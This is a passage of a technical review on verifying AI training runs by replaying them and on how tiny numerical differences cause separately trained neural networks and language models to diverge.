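For the first requirement, they replay some segments and add a cheaper test that can cover all of them. Language models temporarily remember text they have just trained on. For an example d and weights W, the test measures

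M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

This number jumps at the checkpoint just after the model trains on d, then slowly declines. If it does not jump, the developer probably skipped the example or invented the checkpoint. Running the test on 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training. In experiments with a 124-million-weight model, the test detected missing data and fabricated checkpoints. It did not detect secret additions, because a verifier cannot test for text they do not know about. Replaying the segment did detect additions, even when the extra data amounted to only 5%.

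Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could still escape detection. Their protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training text and there is no complete dataset to hash beforehand. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of post-training.

### Why a tolerance weakens the check

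Both schemes accept a replay that ends close to the declared weights, because rounding makes honest replays on ordinary software differ slightly. Jia and colleagues suggest setting the permitted distance at about the average size of a few training updates.

A verifier who allows for honest rounding differences must also accept any deliberate change of the same size. Such changes can add up, because each replay starts from the developer's checkpoint rather than from where the previous replay ended. If every segment may end 0.01 away from the honest result, a run of 1,000 segments could drift by as much as 10 while passing every check. With a tighter limit, the verifier allows less drift but rejects more honest developers. Nguyen and colleagues used both statistical tests and replay within a tolerance, and rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs.

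With exact arithmetic, only one result is acceptable, so a single differing bit is grounds to reject a segment. The parties can also compare hashes instead of full sets of weights. Hashes don't work for approximate checks because nearly identical files have unrelated hashes.

Exact replay works on models of practical size. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps of models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched the original exactly. The auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, and the provider had to use slower deterministic kernels.

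### Replay on different chips

An auditor often has different hardware from the developer, which can produce slightly different results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes doing the arithmetic with extra digits and rounding after each layer. The results usually differ only in the extra digits, so rounding removes the difference. This fails when a value lies almost exactly between two rounded numbers. If one chip computes 0.12499 and another 0.12501, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

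With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier and a 117-million-weight language model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the log for the language model took up about 20 megabytes per step. The auditor needed only about 20 of the logged choices at each step, but nobody knew in advance which ones. A dishonest trainer could try to exploit the log, though the small number of choices limits how much they could steer the model.

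Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid the log by fixing the order of addition on every chip. A client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their final hashes agree, the client accepts the result. If not, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the training:

- Both providers send hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the first disagreement, and the providers re-run that twentieth of the job with more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they reach a single step, which takes less than 6% of the original computation.
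- Within that step, they compare hashes for each operation. The referee recomputes only the first operation on which they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication.

This gives the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but the client accepts a false result if all of them collude. The total cost at least doubles because two providers do the job. Fixing the order of addition also made training a one-billion-weight model on an A100 take 67% longer. Arun and colleagues could guarantee matching results only when each provider used a single GPU.

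Donaghy and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Verde, removed this restriction in OPEN-1B. An auditor with one consumer device can replay a step that originally ran on six machines with eight GPUs each, by computing each GPU's share in turn and combining the gradients in the original order. The team published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and hashes for the steps between. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, but many could cover it together by each replaying some of the steps. Replaying every step would also catch a single false segment, which random checks usually miss.

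With cryptography, a trainer can produce a mathematical proof that each calculation is correct, so a verifier doesn't need to replay the training. This approach can keep the data secret but is still far too slow for large models. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needs 22 minutes for one training step on 16 small images, compared with six seconds for their own method.

### Reproducible builds and international agreements

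Programmers already use exact repetition to check ordinary software. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program, bit for bit. Projects such as the Linux distribution Debian adopted reproducible builds because publishing source code doesn't protect users if someone has tampered with the computer that compiles it.

In June 2026, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* proposed extending reproducible builds to AI. Developers would list every input to training, make the training deterministic, and either name the required hardware or supply software that gives the same results on other hardware. Independent bodies would repeat the training and publish hashes of the results. An AI system that modifies itself would have to log every change, and its modified training code would have to remain reproducible, though the proposal treats this last condition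 as a research goal. The rules would also have to be affordable to follow.

According to the proposal, it is unrealistic to require most organisations to fully reproduce a trillion-weight model at 2026 prices. It recommends starting with small models and letting outsiders reproduce only samples of larger runs. Developers could declare a numerical tolerance where exact repetition is infeasible, but that would bring back the weakness of approximate checks.

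Some proposals for treaties on AI development also include replay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which data centre operators keep registers of the work their chips have done. Inspectors would repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and ideally would learn only whether the declaration was correct. Secrecy is a major obstacle because governments might guard the details of their training runs as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

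*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends the two requirements of proof-of-training-data to any declared computation, including the everyday use of a finished model. It also suggests requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. Replay would confirm that a declared run took place, but it can't reveal a run on chips that a country never declared, so a treaty would need other ways to find those chips.

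### What a successful replay proves

A complete and exact replay proves that the declared data, code and seed produce the declared weights. This rules out secret training data and helps safety testers decide what to test for, since they can see, for example, whether the model trained on texts about computer attacks.

Re-running training does not show that a model is safe. Xia and colleagues say their audit cannot catch harmful data that the provider openly declares, because a provider who trains on it as declared has followed the agreed procedure. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit leaves a model's biases in place but lets an auditor be certain which ones may be present. The second claim is too strong, because the auditor can be certain which texts the model trained on but still has to find out what the model learned from them.

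A replay also doesn't show what would happen with a different recipe, or even a new seed. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the models with the highest and lowest rates of failure disclosure would have passed an audit equally well. A developer could also train with many seeds and submit only the run with the most appealing results. The protocol by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud deliberately allows several attempts by letting the developer add a number of their choice to the dataset's hash. SciCheck's public ledger records every attempt that a scientist submits for checking, but scientists can still try other runs privately first.

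## How a tiny difference grows into a different model

Changing the order in which numbers are added usually alters only the last few digits of the sum. The trained model can still be noticeably different, because training makes many thousands of updates and each one can enlarge the differences left by the previous one.

### How one update enlarges a gap

Suppose two copies of a network train on the same batches and differ in one weight by a small gap δ. Their gradients differ slightly too, because the slope of the loss changes from place to place. Call the rate of that change the curvature, h. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the gap is approximately

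δ′ = (1 − ηh) δ

The loss (w − 3)² has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the gap by a fifth at every step. Near the top of a hill, the curvature is negative. If it is −2, the same learning rate multiplies the gap by 1.2 at every step, and 50 steps enlarge it about 9,100 times. A very narrow valley also enlarges the gap, because each copy overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the other side. With a curvature of 25, for example, the factor is −1.5. In general, the gap grows wherever the curvature is negative or greater than 2/η.

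A real network's curvature differs across a huge number of directions, so a gap can shrink in most of them and still grow in a few. The optimizer's stored values also matter. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to either the weights or one of these averages in a small language model, then continued training. After 200 steps, the effect on the updates was about the same in all three cases.

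### Copy, nudge and train

Frankle et al. and Fort et al. introduced the basic experiment in 2020. They copied a network at different points in training, then trained the copies with different batch orders and different random changes to the images. Copies made at the very start ended in different solutions, while copies made after the first few passes through the data ended in the same one. Because the random differences continued throughout training, the experiment could not show whether a single small difference would have been enough to separate the copies.

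Kwok and colleagues replaced the continuing randomness with a single nudge:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Make two copies.
3. Change the weights of one copy slightly, either at random or in the direction of the gradient from one extra batch.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random changes to the images and the same arithmetic.
5. Compare the two finished networks, mainly by their loss barrier.

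Since everything after the third step is identical, any further growth in the difference comes from training itself.

The loss barrier measures what happens on the straight line between two sets of weights, θ and θ′. A point on that line is a mixture of the two, with a share α of the first. The barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

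For example, a network with two weights, u and v, might multiply its input by uv and have to learn to multiply by 1. Its loss is ½(uv − 1)². The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give a loss of zero. Their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of 1.5625 and a loss of about 0.16, which is the height of the barrier between them. If the barrier between two networks is near zero, an engineer can average their weights and get a network that still works.

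Both solutions in this example multiply the input by 1, so a barrier does not prove that two networks behave differently. Larger networks have the same ambiguity, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not the output. Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for a reordering of neurons that would line up the two copies, but the reorderings they tried did not lower the barriers. The copies also differed in their internal activity, and differed more when the barrier was high. A better search might still find a reordering that works, but the evidence suggests that the networks had learned different things.

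The main experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. At the start of training, nudging the weights by 0.01% of their scale produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight. After only 0.5% of training, the same nudges had much less effect. By the halfway point, only a nudge of about 10% of the initial scale produced a barrier.

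For this kind of network, the first few hundred or few thousand steps decide much of the final solution. Rounding differences are present from the first step, when the network is most sensitive to them.

### Warm-up, batch size and width

Kwok and colleagues also tested which changes to the recipe make training less sensitive. Their standard run spent the first 2% of training on warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. Making the warm-up ten times longer or the batches four times larger improved stability. Based on the formula for the gap, a lower learning rate early on may help because it slows the gap's growth where the curvature is negative and raises 2/η, the curvature above which a narrow valley enlarges gaps.

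Making the network shallower and wider, with a similar number of weights, helped more than any other single change. Kwok and colleagues suggest that training a wide network is closer to training a linear model, which is easier to keep stable. Switching to Adam made training more sensitive, as did weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. Combining the wide network with the longer warm-up worked better than either alone, but a nudge at the very start still left a barrier.

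### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

A pretrained network tolerates far larger perturbations than a randomly initialised one. For the image classifiers, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable. Pretraining on a set of photographs in 100 classes and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 was also more stable than the reverse.

The pattern was different for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a model that classifies text, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks: deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Longer pretraining also sometimes made OLMo, an open model that writes text, less stable when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems.

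Kwok and colleagues speculate that the later checkpoints fit their pretraining data too closely and become brittle. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible for MultiBERT, which went through its data about 100 times. A developer can't assume that more pretraining will make a language model's fine-tuning results more consistent.

### Why plain chaos is a poor fit

If training behaved like the rule 4x(1 − x), the distance between two copies of a network would grow exponentially for much of the run, and copies that started closer together would take longer to reach a given distance.

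Kwok and colleagues found that the distance and the barrier both grew during training, but not exponentially, and that the curves for nudges of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. Other researchers, including Herrmann and colleagues in 2022, have reported exponential separation. Both findings could be right if the exponential growth ends within a few steps. Once the gap is no longer small, the formula for a single update stops being accurate and growth can level off. Liu and colleagues found signs of this in their language model, where the difference between the two copies' updates after 200 steps hardly depended on the size of the nudge.

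Distance is also an unreliable measure of how different two models are. In the image classifiers, copies that were farther apart had higher barriers between them, but Kwok and colleagues found little or no relationship between distance and barrier height in the fine-tuned language models.

### Sensitive periods later in pretraining

A language model can also become sensitive to tiny changes long after training starts. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps, copied it at ten checkpoints, and each time nudged one copy by about one part in 100,000. Two hundred steps after a nudge at step 2,000, the two copies' updates differed by 96% of their length. The difference was only 4% when the nudge came at step 4,000.

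Liu and colleagues describe the copies nudged at step 2,000 as taking nearly independent steps. This is somewhat too strong, because two unrelated updates of equal length would differ by about 141%. The effect on the models' output was nevertheless large:

| After 1,000 further steps | Nudged at step 2,000 | Nudged at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where the most likely next token differs | About 27% | 1–1.5% |
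| Generated texts that remain identical | 0% | 75% |
| Benchmark answers that remain the same | 87% | 99% |

The average loss on new text was roughly 4 and differed by at most 0.06. In one comparison, the sensitive copy answered 28 of 200 questions about everyday physics differently from the other copy, but both got exactly 56% right.

Two models can have nearly the same loss but predict different words, because many predictions are close to a tie. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.301 and another 0.300. Swapping these probabilities changes the most likely word but hardly affects the loss. When the model writes text by always taking the most likely word, however, the swap changes the context for everything that follows. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, since newly right answers offset newly wrong ones.

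The timing of the sensitive period varied with the seed. With two other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, and the second was much less sensitive than the others. The stable checkpoints always came in the last fifth of training. The effect was far weaker in a version of OLMo with 1.5 billion weights, where the most likely token changed at 2.3% of positions and 64% of texts stayed identical after 1,000 steps. But that test continued the training of an existing model, so it doesn't show how sensitive a model of that size is earlier in pretraining.

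These results limit how far the 0.5% figure generalises. Kwok and colleagues obtained it from an image classifier trained without Adam, and they compared barriers rather than individual predictions. Runs can also separate late in reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues continued training from a halfway checkpoint, and the continuations separated.

### Riddled basins

The basin of attraction of a training outcome is the set of all starting points from which training reaches that outcome. A basin is like a river's catchment in a mountain range. A raindrop that lands well inside the catchment reaches the same river even if the wind moves it a little, but a drop that lands near the ridge may end up in a different river.

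Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* that neural network training can have riddled basins. Around any point in such a basin, some fraction of every neighbourhood, however small, leads to a different outcome.

The analysis begins with a network of two neurons, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight, for four weights in total. If the two neurons start with identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. The points where their weights match form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights, so training that starts on this plane never leaves it. On a second plane, the weights of one neuron are the negatives of the other's. From most random starting points, training moves the weights towards one of these two planes.

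A basin becomes riddled when several conditions hold together:

- Training on the plane moves chaotically instead of settling down.
- The plane attracts nearby points on average.
- Some exceptional paths on the plane push nearby points away.
- The points that leave have another destination available, such as the second plane.

Ly and Gong tested these conditions numerically with a learning rate of 2.5. On average over the long run, small distances along the plane grew by about 17% per step, a sign of chaos, while distances from the plane shrank by about 6% per step. But distances from the plane grew in a quarter of the 32-step stretches they examined, so a network can approach the plane for a long time and still end up elsewhere. The starting points that escape are scattered throughout the basin because the chaotic motion comes arbitrarily close to the exceptional paths.

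To measure how finely the basins are interwoven, they trained pairs of networks whose starting weights differed by at most ε, and recorded the share f(ε) that reached different ends. For small ε, this share follows

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

The number φ is the uncertainty exponent. Halving the chance of a different outcome requires starting weights that agree 2^(1/φ) times more closely.

| Uncertainty exponent φ | Extra precision needed to halve the chance of a different end |
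|---|---|
| 1, as with a smooth boundary | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.08 | About 5,800 times |
| 0.0126 | About 8 × 10²³ times |

The last exponent is an estimate for the four-weight network, given in one version of the paper. No common number format is that precise; single precision has about seven decimal digits.

### From four weights to deep networks

The deep-network experiments used a 12-layer image classifier with 12,036 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Ly and Gong trained it to recognise handwritten digits, deliberately mislabelling half the training images. This made the task harder and caused many neurons to shut down, with all their weights shrinking towards zero. The researchers defined a network's destination as the set of neurons that had shut down by the end of training, and found 1,772 different destinations on one two-dimensional slice of starting points.

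Ly and Gong trained tens of thousands of such networks. Around their chosen starting point, the uncertainty exponent was 0.000, give or take 0.002, so starting two networks closer together did not make them more likely to reach the same outcome. They then flipped single last bits, the smallest changes the number format allows. Pairs of networks that differed only in this way reached different outcomes with probability 0.477.

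Two networks can shut down different neurons and still give much the same answers, so Ly and Gong also measured churn, the share of inputs on which two models give different predictions. Churn levelled off at about 2.9%, however close the starting weights were. The networks in their map averaged about 97.6% accuracy on test images, and two networks with that accuracy can disagree on at most 4.8% of them. A churn of 2.9% on such images would mean that many of the two networks' errors are different.

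Summers and Dinneen reported in 2021 that changing one bit of one weight can cause about as much variation as several sources of randomness combined. Ly and Gong compared one-bit flips, larger nudges and new seeds, with 100 runs of each, and found a similar spread in test accuracy in every case. Reducing the size of rounding errors without removing them is therefore unlikely to make such a network much more reproducible.

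The evidence for riddled basins is much weaker in deep networks than in the four-weight model. Ly and Gong could check the conditions one by one in the small model, though even there they inferred the exceptional paths from fluctuations instead of locating them. In the deep classifier they saw the expected pattern at the scales a computer can represent, and they call it "riddling-like". They note that nobody knows the full set of possible destinations for many architectures. For those networks they propose measuring churn instead, which can reveal sensitivity but not its geometric cause.

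Rounding can also hide the pattern. When Ly and Gong trained the classifier on correctly labelled digits, churn averaged 3.5% over a wide range of nudge sizes but suddenly fell to zero for the smallest nudges.

In Ly and Gong's experiments, repeating a run from an identical start gave an identical result when the batch order was fixed and the run used an ordinary processor. This qualifies their claim that riddled basins make outcomes unpredictable even when the starting point is known exactly. Audits that replay a run still work, but a developer can't infer a run's result from another run that started almost the same way.

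### Fractal boundaries and a provable case

Sensitivity to training settings has a similar geometry. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped which combinations of settings, such as learning rates, let a network train and which make it diverge. The boundary between them is a fractal, meaning that magnifying any part of it reveals new detail. This held for deep linear networks, networks with two common kinds of neuron, and even training on a single example. Sohl-Dickstein still found new detail after magnifying the boundary more than ten billion times.

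A fractal boundary is less of an obstacle to prediction than a riddled basin. The boundary takes up no volume, so a developer can avoid the uncertainty by choosing settings well away from it. A riddled basin has no such settings, because every starting point in it has others nearby that lead to a different outcome.

Liang and Montúfar (2025) proved in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* that training can be unpredictable in a family of problems that includes the two-weight network. They derived an exact critical learning rate for almost every starting point. Training reaches a solution if the learning rate is below this value and fails if it is above. For a start at u = 3 and v = 1, the critical rate is about 0.44.

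Training is stable at smaller learning rates, but the final weights are hard to predict when the learning rate is close to the critical value. Any neighbourhood of a starting point on the edge of convergence, however small, contains starting points that lead to very different final weights. Some end near (1, 1), others at lopsided solutions such as (4, 0.25), and exceptional ones at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero although the loss is not at its minimum. Knowing the starting point more precisely does not narrow this range.

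Liang and Montúfar trace this behaviour to folding. One update can stretch a region of weights and fold it back over itself, so that several starting points land in the same place and nearby points move apart. The rule 4x(1 − x) does the same to the numbers between 0 and 1, since it stretches each half of that range over the whole. Liang and Montúfar also observed chaotic behaviour in deep networks trained on real data, but their proof of unpredictable outcomes covers only the simpler problems.

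### Learning rate, performance and reproducibility

An obvious remedy for sensitivity is a lower learning rate, but this often makes training less effective. Ly and Gong compared the churn between networks with nearly identical starts at different learning rates:

| Network and task | Learning rate | Average churn |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, correct labels | 0.1 | 3.5% |
| The same | 0.001 | About 0.4% |
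| BERT, classifying film reviews as positive or negative | 0.00005, close to the best | 27% |
| The same | 0.0000001 | 0.1% |

Because each review has only two possible labels, one model must be wrong whenever two disagree. Two BERT models that disagree on 27% of reviews must therefore have an average error rate of at least 13.5%, so some of the churn comes from runs that did badly. The lower learning rate is 500 times smaller, and two copies that barely change during training have little opportunity to diverge. Their agreement is weak evidence about whether a recipe can be both effective and reproducible.

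*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) provides separate evidence for a trade-off between fast training and robustness to small changes. It measured how many passes through the data a network needed to reach 90% accuracy on held-out examples at different learning rates. The learning rate that needed the fewest passes was in the range where nearly every starting point was sensitive to small changes.

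The instability itself may be useful. When the curvature exceeds 2/η, training overshoots and leaves the narrow valley, so raising the learning rate η rules out more of the sharp solutions. The same overshooting widens the gap between two copies of the network. Wang and Roberts argue that training instabilities favour flatter solutions, and the University of Oxford's *New study explains why neural networks prefer flatter solutions* connects their finding to the good performance of large networks on new data. However, Liang and Montúfar found no general preference for flat solutions near the critical learning rate in their simpler problems, because nearby starting points led to solutions of every sharpness below 2/η.

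Ly and Gong found a trade-off in most of the configurations they tested. One exception was the digit classifier trained on correct labels, where a learning rate of 0.1 produced the higher churn without the usual link to the best training performance.

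## How much separately pretrained models differ

Ly and Gong's small networks gave different answers on a few percent of images, even when they started with almost the same weights. This does not show whether one network is better than another or has an ability the other lacks.

### The case that the variation is harmless

Training the same image classifier with different seeds produces different test scores. Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that in standard training, nearly all of this variation comes from the limited size of the test set.

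Jordan trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best network scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Little of this spread seems to come from some networks being really better than others. When Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves, the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

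This happens because a network's errors on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% were right about another. If these successes were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. A test score therefore behaves like the result of 10,000 coin tosses, each with its own bias. Simulated tosses gave a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the real one. Jordan estimates that true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of similar images, varies between runs by only 0.033 points.

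Some spread in test scores is unavoidable. Among images that 30% of the networks label "cat", about 30% really are cats. Jordan proved that, for problems with two classes, this property makes the variance of the test error approximately

error rate / (2 × number of test examples)

as long as true accuracy hardly varies. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points. The formula closely matched the spread on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

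In such cases, a developer gains almost nothing by training with many seeds and keeping the model with the best test score. This argument applies to average accuracy, but networks can still differ on individual images. On the image that 36.2% of networks get right, one of two randomly chosen networks will be right and the other wrong 46% of the time.

Jordan also found cases where runs differ in true accuracy:

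- Classifiers that trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64 had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points.
- BERT-large, a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, had one of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base.
- Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, varied by 0.034 points on new photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches.

In Jordan's tests, the learning rate with the highest average accuracy also had the smallest spread in accuracy, and doubling that rate increased the true variance about fivefold. These results are more encouraging than Ly and Gong's, but Ly and Gong measured churn rather than the spread in accuracy.

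### Equal scores and unfamiliar inputs

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues had already described the problem that the sketches are an example of. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere.

In an underspecified problem, the training data do not favour one solution over another, so something as arbitrary as the seed can decide between them. A flaw in the data, by contrast, can mislead every run. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so a classifier can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Retraining with a new seed is unlikely to remove this mistake, because the ink does help the classifier predict the labels in its training data.

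D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

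They found a similar problem in a system for detecting eye disease. Ten versions of the system performed consistently on images from camera types in the training data, but varied more on images from a new type. Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, was about the same for two of the versions on the familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. The test with the new camera type used only 287 images, but chance would not easily explain the extra variation.

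McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On new sentences similar to the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

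McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the sentences contain the same words will predict that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The familiar test could not identify which copies relied on the shortcut, because it contained too few sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

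All 100 copies started from the same pretrained model. Researchers have to repeat pretraining from the beginning to find out how much it varies.

### Fifty language models trained from scratch

The largest public collection of such repeats is *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025). It adds 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Together with the five originals, that makes 50 runs. The seed changes the starting weights and how the software shuffles and packs documents into batches. Every run takes 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens, and the team published 154 checkpoints from each.

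Average performance was mostly stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and learned grammatical and other linguistic information at about the same stage of training. But on several harder tests, no model did better than guessing, so those tests could not have revealed a difference.

Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for answers that match by luck:

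κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000 to the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. They disagree on more than a third of the questions even though their total scores are similar. Models this small have to guess at many questions, which may account for part of the disagreement.

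Separately pretrained models are more alike in their internal workings than in their answers. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how much attention each token receives in the fifty models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement between one run and the average of the other nine runs of the same size was 0.78 for the smallest models and about 0.95 and 0.94 for the two largest sizes.

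Two of the fifty runs were outliers in accuracy, both among the ten at the largest size, and they were the only runs with loss spikes. Statistics of their weights, such as overall size and variance, began to differ from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell. But forecasting a run's final performance from these statistics required at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps, so the warning would have saved little computation. Two bad runs out of ten are too few to establish how often this recipe fails, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%.

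Tests of gender bias gave widely varying results across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' actual biases differ less than the results suggest. This is plausible because the tests are small and some of their questions are poor, but the experiment could not show how much of the variation came from the tests and how much from real differences between the models.

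### When word predictions converge and diverge

Multiple-choice answers reveal only a model's preferred option. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that Pythia models with different seeds give to the next token. If two models give a token w the probabilities p(w) and p′(w), the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

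D = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / p′(w))

where the sum covers every possible token. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. If one model gives two words 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51 using natural logarithms.

The models did not simply become more alike, or less alike, as training went on:

| Training steps | What the models learn | Differences between seeds |
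|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; every token is about equally likely | Hardly change |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Shrink sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Grow sharply |
| After 2,000 | Better use of the preceding text | Shrink slowly in larger models, but stay about the same in the smallest |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models got better at predicting real text while their predictions became less similar. This can happen because models that have learned only how common each word is all make the same mistakes. Once they start to use context, one may first learn to use the previous word while another learns to use the topic of the paragraph, so both improve but their predictions differ.

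After diverging, larger models became similar again faster. The smallest models differed about as much at the end of training as at the start, when they agreed only because none of them had learned anything.

Fehlauer and colleagues also found that models with different seeds agree closely on common words and function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the models end training further apart than they started. The average therefore understates how much they differ on the words that carry most of a text's meaning. The study used fewer than 5,000 tokens of English and five of the ten seeds. At the largest model size, one of the five runs was an outlier, which makes the convergence of the larger models more notable.

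### Abilities that only some runs learn

These averages can also hide abilities that a model either has or lacks. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the Pythia models on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated series of numbers. In a given run, the ability usually appeared abruptly, but the timing depended on the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the series, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, and on average they learned it earlier.

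Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after an ability appeared and imposed them on the checkpoint just before. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability, which is good evidence that it had been missing those patterns and little else.

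Ten seeds are too few to show the shape of a distribution. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition, using 200 seeds at each size, and on counting, using 250. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one of models that mostly failed.

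Models with a single layer perfectly added numbers of the lengths seen in training, but they failed on longer numbers no matter how wide the models were. Success on longer numbers first appeared abruptly at three layers, and the share of runs that succeeded then rose gradually as models grew.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst digit, which changes smoothly. They did this because the original scoring, which counts an answer only if every digit is right, could have created the clusters. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time would get a 40-digit sum right about 1.5% of the time, while one at 99% would do so 67% of the time. Other researchers have argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from this effect.

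Repeating the pretraining of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so they used a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen2.5, an existing family of models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

| Model and share of exam questions in the training data | Results of the 80 runs |
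|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, 5% | Most score near 0% |
| 0.5 billion weights, 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion weights, over 20% | All score around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion weights, 10% | All score around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model has not learned to answer in the required format. The clusters therefore mainly reflect whether a model learned the format, rather than how much it knows about the exam subjects.

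The larger model's runs also split when the share of exam questions was lower. It trained for five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller model, so its size may not be the only reason it did better at 10%. The 80 runs also shared nearly all of their pretrained weights, so they may vary less than separately pretrained models do, or in different ways.

The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have missed the split.

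Larger models can also vary more between seeds than smaller ones. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. Given "The dog that can swim has barked", the correct rule moves "has" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can the dog that swim has barked?" In one comparison, three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%, because they applied one rule consistently and the seed helped determine which.

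### How a gradual change looks like a jump

Researchers usually train one model at each size and plot the scores. If the scores of same-sized models fall into two clusters, plotting only one model per size can make a steady improvement look sudden.

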